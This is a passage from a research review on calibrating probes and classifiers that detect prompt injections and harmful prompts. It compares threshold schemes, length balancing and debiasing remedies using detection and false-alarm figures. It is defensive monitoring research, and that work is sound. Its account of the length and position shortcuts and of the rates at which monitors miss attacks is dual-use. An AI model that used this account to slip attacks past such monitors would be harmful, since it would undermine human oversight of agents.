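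*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) found a similar limit in text-based injection detectors. Adding attack-like harmless prompts to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar prompts written for the benchmark, but most false alarms remained on security-related prompts from public collections. Adding more training examples of the same kind did not change this. Shire and Kim did not test training examples matched to the public collections.

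### Thresholds set on an application's own traffic

An operator can also keep the probe unchanged and choose a stricter threshold that flags 1% of a sample of the application's normal tool outputs. The sample must be nearly free of attacks. If 2% of it were attacks and they had the highest scores, the threshold would be higher than half of the attacks' scores.

Kale and Vishwanath compared this method with the default threshold and with a threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs in the training applications. They assumed that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack and that each flagged output goes to a slower second check. "Attacks stopped" is the share of successful attacks (those the agent carried out) that the probe flags.

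| Applications and threshold | Checks per million, standard probe | Attacks stopped, standard probe | Checks per million, matched data | Attacks stopped, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, default | 315,000 | 100% | 74,000 | 99% |
| Familiar, from training applications | 20,000 | 79% | 21,000 | 95% |
| Familiar, from own traffic | 18,000 | 86% | 31,000 | 94% |
| New, default | 290,000 | 100% | 41,000 | 88% |
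| New, from training applications | 60,000 | 80% | 37,000 | 82% |
| New, from own traffic | 23,000 | 87% | 21,000 | 74% |

(Medians over six models.)

A million tool outputs contain 10,000 attacks and 990,000 normal outputs. At the default threshold in familiar applications, the standard probe leads to 315,000 checks. At most 10,000 of these can be attacks, so at least 305,000 are false alarms, or about 31% of normal outputs. The retrained probe produces at least 64,000 false alarms, or about 6.5% of normal outputs. At one second per check, checking takes about 88 hours for the standard probe and 21 hours for the retrained probe.

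A threshold that flagged every attack and exactly 1% of normal outputs would require 19,900 checks, 10,000 of them on attacks and 9,900 on normal outputs. Most of the rows with stricter thresholds are close to that. The retrained probe needed 31,000 checks in familiar applications because Kale and Vishwanath set the threshold on half of the user tasks and tested it on the other half, where it flagged more than the intended 1% of normal outputs, including 16% on Gemma-4-31B.

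A strict threshold hides much of the position shortcut. Clean twins are normal tool outputs, and only 1% of normal outputs score above the threshold, so most twins fall below it even though the shortcut raises their scores. Most successful attacks score high enough that the probe still catches them.

In new applications, the standard probe then stops 87% of successful attacks and the retrained one 74%, for a similar number of checks. The standard probe does better on five of the six models. The exception is Gemma-4-31B, where it stops 40% and the retrained probe stops 64%. An operator who has a clean sample of the new application's traffic may therefore do better with the standard probe.

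That advice depends on how often the traffic contains harmless instructions, which are rare in AgentDojo but common in an inbox. Kale and Vishwanath project that if half of the normal outputs in a new application included one, the standard probe would need 81,000 checks per million and the retrained probe 45,000.

The matched data also contributed little to the rise from 79% to 95% in attacks stopped in familiar applications, because the new classifier already stopped 91% when trained on the standard data. With only 48 to 163 successful attacks per model, the difference between that classifier and the fully retrained probe was clear on just one of the six models.

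*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* describes a probe with separate thresholds for user requests and model replies, because harmless requests and harmless replies have different score distributions. The developers then move both thresholds by the same amount until the probe flags at most 5% of harmless validation sessions. Because they count whole sessions, the thresholds allow for the extra chances of a false alarm in a long session, at least at the lengths in the validation data.

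At those thresholds, the probe flagged 5.4% of harmless sessions in the main test set but only 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions. The validation sessions were chosen to be difficult. A company that mainly serves programmers could therefore lower the thresholds and catch more misuse for the same number of false alarms.

### A separate threshold for each length

Software can count a prompt's tokens exactly, so an operator could also use a different threshold for each length. In the earlier two-feature example, the score was 2u + 2z, where u is content and z is length, so a threshold that rises by 2 for each unit of z cancels the length term. The probe then has a 1% false alarm rate at every length and detects 37% of harmful prompts, the same as a probe trained on content alone.

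The operator gives up some detection in return. With a single threshold, the original probe detects 69% of harmful prompts as long as they remain longer than harmless ones. Wide length bands also cancel only part of the length term, so recalibrating on all the long prompts together left detection at 18%.

Nobody appears to have tested length-specific thresholds on a harmfulness probe. The closest test concerns software that detects AI-written text. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, studied scores that are averages over tokens. If the average score of human text doesn't depend on length, a threshold with false-alarm rate α at n₀ tokens has, at n tokens, the rate

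1 − Φ(z₁₋α √(n/n₀))

where z₁₋α is the number of standard deviations above the mean that gives a rate of α. A 1% rate becomes 5.0% at half the length and 12.2% at a quarter, because averages over fewer tokens vary more.

For Binoculars, a detector of AI-generated text, a threshold set to give a 5% false-alarm rate at 200 tokens gave 29.4% at 10 tokens. For another detector, the same procedure gave only 1.0%, because its average score for human text fell as passages got shorter. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average rate to about 5% for all three detectors at all six lengths.

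A mean-pooled harmfulness probe also averages over tokens, so short harmless prompts could raise more false alarms for the same reason. The formula would probably overstate the effect, since differences in topic between documents do not average out with length. Readouts that take a maximum instead raise more false alarms on long text. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) tested a text-based detector that takes a maximum. Its false alarm rate at a fixed threshold rose from 6% on 20-word documents to 100% on 2,000-word ones, although its ranking stayed nearly perfect.

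Janga and Zhan's results also show several risks that would carry over to probes:

- Equal false-alarm rates do not give equal detection. With separate thresholds, Binoculars detected 59% of AI-written passages at 200 tokens but only 10.5% at 10 tokens.
- Wide bands bring the error back. One threshold for all passages of 10 to 100 tokens gave Binoculars 10.6% false alarms at 10 tokens and 1.4% at 100.
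- A band can mix different kinds of text. At 50 tokens, a single threshold gave one detector 13.2% false alarms on Wikipedia and 0.8% on news.
- Each band needs its own sample. Under their method, a band with fewer than 99 harmless examples cannot flag anything at a 1% rate. In simulations with 1,000 examples, the actual rate still varied from about 0.5% to 1.7%.

The last point matters most for very long prompts, which are rare in ordinary traffic. Janga and Zhan deal with weak detection by giving no verdict at lengths where the detector catches too little. A harmfulness monitor could instead send every prompt of those lengths to a second check, if there were few enough of them.

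### Balancing length in the training data

A developer could also remove the length shortcut during training by sampling harmful and harmless prompts with the same distribution of lengths. In the two-feature example, z would then have the same distribution in both classes, and the best weight on it would be zero.

No published experiment seems to compare a harmfulness probe's length-related errors before and after balancing its training data for length. Devbunova matched prompt lengths before training probes to detect whether a prompt comes from a test, and the probes then relied on layout instead. Balancing one property leaves the others unchanged, so a probe that can no longer use length may give more weight to formatting.

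Balancing also discards data. If all prompts above 50,000 tokens are harmless, the developer must either drop them or build harmful prompts of that length. Dropping them leaves the probe untested at the lengths where dilution and inflation are worst. The developer could instead pad short harmful requests, but must also pad harmless ones the same way, or the probe may learn to treat the padding as a sign of harm.

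### Seven general remedies

Matched examples and length balancing require the developer to know which property is the problem. For general methods, the developer only needs to know which dataset each example came from, or how examples divide into classes and attack types. Fomin tried seven of them and measured accuracy on datasets left out of training.

| Remedy | What it does | Change in accuracy |
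|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Learns features from which a second classifier cannot identify the dataset | +0.4 points |
| Subspace projection | Deletes the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Reweighting by size | Gives every dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Reweighting by square root of size | Does the same less strongly | −0.5 |
| Reweighting by category | Balances the types of attack | −0.8 |
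| Class balancing | Balances harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Deleting shortcut features | Sets 22 autoencoder features to zero | +0.7 |

(The last remedy used Gemma-3-27B and the others Llama-3.1-8B. Class balancing had two versions.)

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap between cross-validation and the leave-one-dataset-out test. The comparison is rough because the gap is in AUROC and the changes are in accuracy at a fixed threshold. A remedy could improve the ranking, which AUROC measures, without raising accuracy.

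The averages also hide large effects on single datasets. Subspace projection raised accuracy by 21.4 points on the email injections in LLMail and lowered it by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Deleting 16 random directions changed average accuracy by only 0.02 points, so the directions that identify a dataset must also carry information about whether a prompt is malicious.

### Why targeted examples might do better

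Reweighting datasets does not add combinations of prompt and label that are missing from them. Mosscap's system prompt, for example, appears only with malicious messages, so it predicts the malicious label whatever weight the dataset gets. Adversarial training and projection instead try to remove information about which dataset an example came from. But most of Fomin's datasets contain only one class, so removing that information can also remove evidence of an attack. Matched examples, such as benign messages with Mosscap's system prompt, add the missing combinations without removing any information.

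The studies also used different tests, which may explain much of the contrast. Kale and Vishwanath tested for the same shortcuts they trained against, mostly in the same template. Fomin tested on whole datasets with unfamiliar topics, styles and attacks. The tests on new applications are more comparable to Fomin's, and in them the matched data barely improved the ranking of attacks against clean twins, from 0.91 to 0.92 with the same classifier. By that measure, the targeted method did little better than the general ones.

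A developer could compare the two approaches on Fomin's data by attaching Mosscap's password prompt to harmless messages, putting harmless requests inside jailbreak templates, retraining the probe, and repeating the leave-one-dataset-out test. If the probe improved on datasets that share none of those prompts or templates, that would show that matched examples help with more than the shortcuts they target.
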